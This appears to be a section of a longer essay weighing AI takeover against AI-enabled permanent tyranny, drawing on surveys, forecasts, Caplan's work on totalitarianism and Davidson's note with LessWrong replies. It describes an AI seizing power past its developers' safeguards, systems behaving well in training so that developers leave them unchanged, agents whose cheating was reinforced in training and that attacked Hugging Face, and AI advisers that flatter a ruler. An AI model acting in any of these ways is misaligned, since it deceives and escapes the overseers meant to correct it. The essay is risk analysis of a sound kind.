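*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In the survey, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Nobody can rank the two dangers from these figures, because the 73% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 5%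 chance may well be extremely worried about it.

The wording of the questions also mattered. Another group of researchers estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. That median should have been no higher than 5%, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They answered well before agents like those that attacked Hugging Face existed, so the survey is a record of past opinion.

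The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that unaligned AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and futures in which people survive with no hope of recovery. He gave no separate figure for a lasting dictatorship.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

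The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which a panel of AI experts answered questions in May and June 2026. The experts considered one future in which AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030 and another in which it is still only a capable assistant. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in the first future and 2% in the second. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. In the first future, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

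| Outcome | Who estimated it | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar loss of power because of AI | AI researchers, 2023 | Not stated | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | A philosopher, 2020 | 100 years | 10% |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Expert panel, 2026 | To 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Two more large democracies become authoritarian | Expert panel, 2026 | To 2040, if progress is rapid | About 25% |
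| Totalitarian world government that lasts 1,000 years | An economist, 2008 | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |

The last two rows both concern oppressive government, but they differ in permanence. A country that becomes authoritarian can become democratic again, as Brazil and Chile did, while Caplan's world government would last for at least a thousand years. Caplan's 5% also covers ten centuries, so it works out at about 0.5% per century if the risk is constant, a twentieth of Ord's figure. But if AI makes such a government possible within decades, most of the 5% could fall in this century.

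Some of the figures also mix the two dangers. The panel's 10% leaves out an AI takeover that kills few people, and it could include a war that governments fight with AI weapons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the paths to catastrophe into people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. But one of its examples, a rogue AI that develops biological weapons for malicious people, fits both categories.

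A 2019 survey that Martin used came closer to separating the two risks. Researchers were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which kind was most likely. Their median answers put about 40% of the probability on war, misuse and "other" causes, which leaves roughly 60% for scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong aims. But "other" accounted for half of the 40%, and the researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7. Martin rated the plausibility of lasting totalitarianism as low because totalitarian states have been rare, and he thought a milder increase in authoritarianism was more likely.

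The blogger Scott Alexander also split his estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, giving a 20% chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance, or 24% overall, that something else will permanently limit what humanity can achieve. The 24% covers partly misaligned AI, AI that obeys a regime with abhorrent values, and disasters such as nuclear war. Regimes would rank well behind extinction by AI if they accounted for a third of it, or 8 percentage points, but would rank first if they accounted for nearly all of it.

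### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) considers who would do more harm after a takeover, an AI or a person who used AI to take over. Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's report about coups, leans towards thinking that the AI would do less harm. He presents this as a rough note rather than a firm conclusion.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system, and he expects the AI to behave better. He argues that people often fall short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness helped their ancestors and still benefits them in daily life. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and they can watch a system in training much more closely than a society can watch its members.

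However, an average person does not take over the world, and an AI system that did would have got past its developers' safeguards. Davidson accepts that this makes the system's values look worse, but perhaps only moderately. Developers try to teach a system both to accept correction and to want good things, and they could fail at the first but succeed at the second. For example, a system might seize power because it wants to cure diseases and refuses to let anyone interfere.

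Davidson thinks a person who seizes power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative or callous. People also hurt others out of revenge or for pleasure, which an AI system with strange aims would have no obvious reason to do. He adds that an AI system able to take over would be clever enough to avoid catastrophic blunders, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

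He also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. A ruler who has everything he wants and no rivals has less reason to mistreat people. And developers may train future AI systems mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming, which would reward the systems more for getting things done than for being kind. Those systems might then use the world's resources for something of no value to people.

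The attack on Hugging Face makes this last worry more serious, because training had reinforced the agents' cheating. But the investigators did not describe the agents as wanting to hurt anyone.

The note also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and several readers there rejected the first step of its argument. They argued that a capable system would behave well in training whatever its aims, because good behaviour earns rewards and keeps its developers from changing it. Its kindness would then be poor evidence of how it would use absolute power. Others doubted that its aims would make sense to people. One system trained to recognise tumours learned to recognise measuring rulers instead, apparently because rulers often appeared in the tumour pictures.

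Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Harder alignment would make an AI takeover both more likely and more deadly. If alignment is easy, an AI takeover would be unlikely and perhaps fairly mild, so a human takeover would look worse by comparison.

Another reader argued that AI is much more likely to cause extinction, since almost nobody wants everyone else dead. Even a cruel ruler usually wants other people's love, obedience or fear. A critic replied that a dictator might prefer AI companions and servants, and could then kill the people he no longer needed. This is possible, but only if the ruler doesn't care whether his admirers are human. Extinction by a misaligned system requires less, because the system could kill everyone just by using the land and energy that people need.

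### Extinction and lasting oppression

Comparing extinction with oppression requires deciding how bad life under oppression would be. Suppose a year without people is worth 0 and a year in a free world is worth 1. A year under a dictator could be worth between 0 and 1 if most people were safe and comfortable but had no say in how they lived. Alexander expects something like this after most successful coups, because a secure dictator in a very rich world would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people are not that sadistic.

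A year under a worse regime could have negative value. Caplan suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He points out that three-quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, so a death count would miss much of what such a regime does to survivors.

Whether an oppressive regime is worse than extinction can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for a thousand years, and count each free year as +1, each year of oppression as −1, and extinction as 0. If the regime fell after 100 years, the 900 free years that followed would bring the total to 800, far better than extinction. If it lasted 500 years, the total would be 0, and any longer would be worse than extinction. Under a crueller regime, at −9 a year, the total would fall to 0 after only 100 years of oppression, even with 900 free years afterward.

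Some philosophers would not add up the years like this, because they think it harms nobody if a happy person is never born. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people who die, but the loss of later generations is no further harm. Centuries of oppression would still harm every generation that lived through them, and later happiness would not make up for it. Other philosophers think humanity's survival is valuable in itself, so they would accept a great deal of suffering to preserve it. The two groups could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which outcome is worse.

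### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to remake the people they rule, from ordinary dictatorships, which mostly want to stay in power. He thinks the totalitarian regimes that collapsed were unlucky and could have lasted much longer. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals would have preferred a less aggressive foreign policy.

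Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and told the Communist Party that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised its most loyal members. Later leaders stopped this criticism, but as they grew old it became harder to find a reliable successor from Stalin's time. In 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping returned farming largely to private hands within a few years of Mao's death. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan thinks it is no longer totalitarian.

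Caplan thinks these leaders moderated their rule mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials had the most contact with the outside world, so they were especially likely to lose faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as Albania did under communism. But then it could not borrow foreign ideas, and eventually it would fall so far behind that another country could overthrow it at little risk.

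A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. This is why Caplan's estimate is 250 times as high if the world becomes one country as if the number of countries does not fall.

Caplan underrates the economy when he denies that unaffordable policies made these regimes change. Communist rule was secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, but the Soviet economy was stagnating when the party chose Gorbachev, and this gave his colleagues a reason to accept a reformer. Caplan concedes that there are very few cases to learn from, since the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as roughly one case.

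### How AI could keep such a regime in power

Caplan feared that a regime might solve the problem of succession by keeping its leader alive indefinitely, or by using brain scans and genetic tests to keep doubters out of the party. AI could offer a simpler solution by letting a ruler hand the government over to systems that would keep following his instructions after he died. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that such systems could preserve a set of values for millions of years by keeping many copies and correcting errors. This would work only if the systems' goals matched the ruler's, so a regime would have to solve the alignment problem before it could make itself permanent this way.

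AI could also stop officials from turning against the regime. Caplan thinks better surveillance of ordinary people would do little to make totalitarianism last, because after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from party members who secretly doubted it. AI that had read an official's messages for thirty years might detect such doubts before he reached the top, and replacing officials with AI would remove the people who might have them. The studies of Chinese surveillance cannot test this, because they measure its effect on protests and arrests, not on officials.

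The example of freer countries would also have less influence. If AI could do research as well as people, an isolated country might keep inventing things and so avoid the weakness that made isolation dangerous. A breakthrough in AI might even let one country subjugate all the others, as Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). Caplan answered that modern communications made it highly implausible that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. His answer is convincing if progress is gradual and rivals are only a few months behind, but much less so if a lead of a few months is enough to subjugate them.

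### What could still bring it down

A regime would need to be extraordinarily stable to last a thousand years. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting that long. Even with a 0.1% chance each year, it would be more likely to collapse than survive.

Foreign countries are the most obvious source of that remaining risk, as long as some are free and have good AI. The ruling group could also split, especially if its members controlled different AI systems. A ruler could change his mind, or leave instructions so vague that his AI systems interpreted them differently. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers a permanent regime not particularly likely, because it would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

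Totalitarian rulers also tend to hear too little bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Caplan explains such failures partly by officials' fear that reporting a problem would seem disloyal. A ruler who rewarded only pleasant answers could train AI advisers to flatter him, even if they had no reason to fear him. He might then miss the signs that his own AI was misaligned. If it removed him, the dictatorship would end, but his people might be no better off.

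An AI takeover would have fewer of these weaknesses from the start. AI systems do not grow old, so they might never need successors. Any free country that remained might not lead them to question their rule. People who survived the takeover might still regain power if the systems fought each other or broke down, but extinction would be permanent.

### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

The invented example below shows how people can use the same method and rank the two dangers in opposite order. The method is to multiply each danger's probability by its harm. The example assumes that an AI takeover means extinction and sets the harm of extinction at 100.

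| Assumption | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of lasting tyranny | Harm of tyranny | Expected harm of takeover | Expected harm of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Alignment is easier | 2% | 6% | 60 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Progress is slower | 2% | 4% | 60 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Institutions are weaker | 10% | 20% | 60 | 10 | 12 |
| Tyranny is worse than extinction | 10% | 5% | 250 | 10 | 12.5 |

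The technology is the greater danger at the starting point, but each of the four changes makes tyranny the greater one. Easier alignment makes AI takeover less likely, but it slightly raises the chance of tyranny by giving a tyrant more reliable machines. Alexander's estimates suggest that a large change of this kind is plausible. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AI would want to eliminate humanity given companies' present safety efforts, and that the chance would be 50% if companies did only what normal business incentives encourage.

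In the example, slower progress cuts the chance of takeover to a fifth of its earlier level, the same proportional drop as in the expert panel's forecasts of AI-related catastrophe. The chance of tyranny falls less because governments can already use existing AI for surveillance. Someone who thinks slower progress would give courts and parliaments time to adapt could reasonably lower the chance of tyranny further, which would make the technology the larger risk again.

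Trust in institutions affects how likely people think both dangers are. People who trust governments will give tyranny a low probability, and may also expect regulators to prevent an AI takeover. If they halve both probabilities, the ranking stays the same. It changes only if they think institutions are better at restraining one danger than the other. For example, someone might trust the courts to stop a president from seizing power but doubt that any official could recognise a misaligned system.

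The last row depends on values rather than forecasts. Someone who believes that any surviving humanity is better than none must rate the harm of tyranny below 100, so tyranny can be the larger risk only if it is more probable than extinction.
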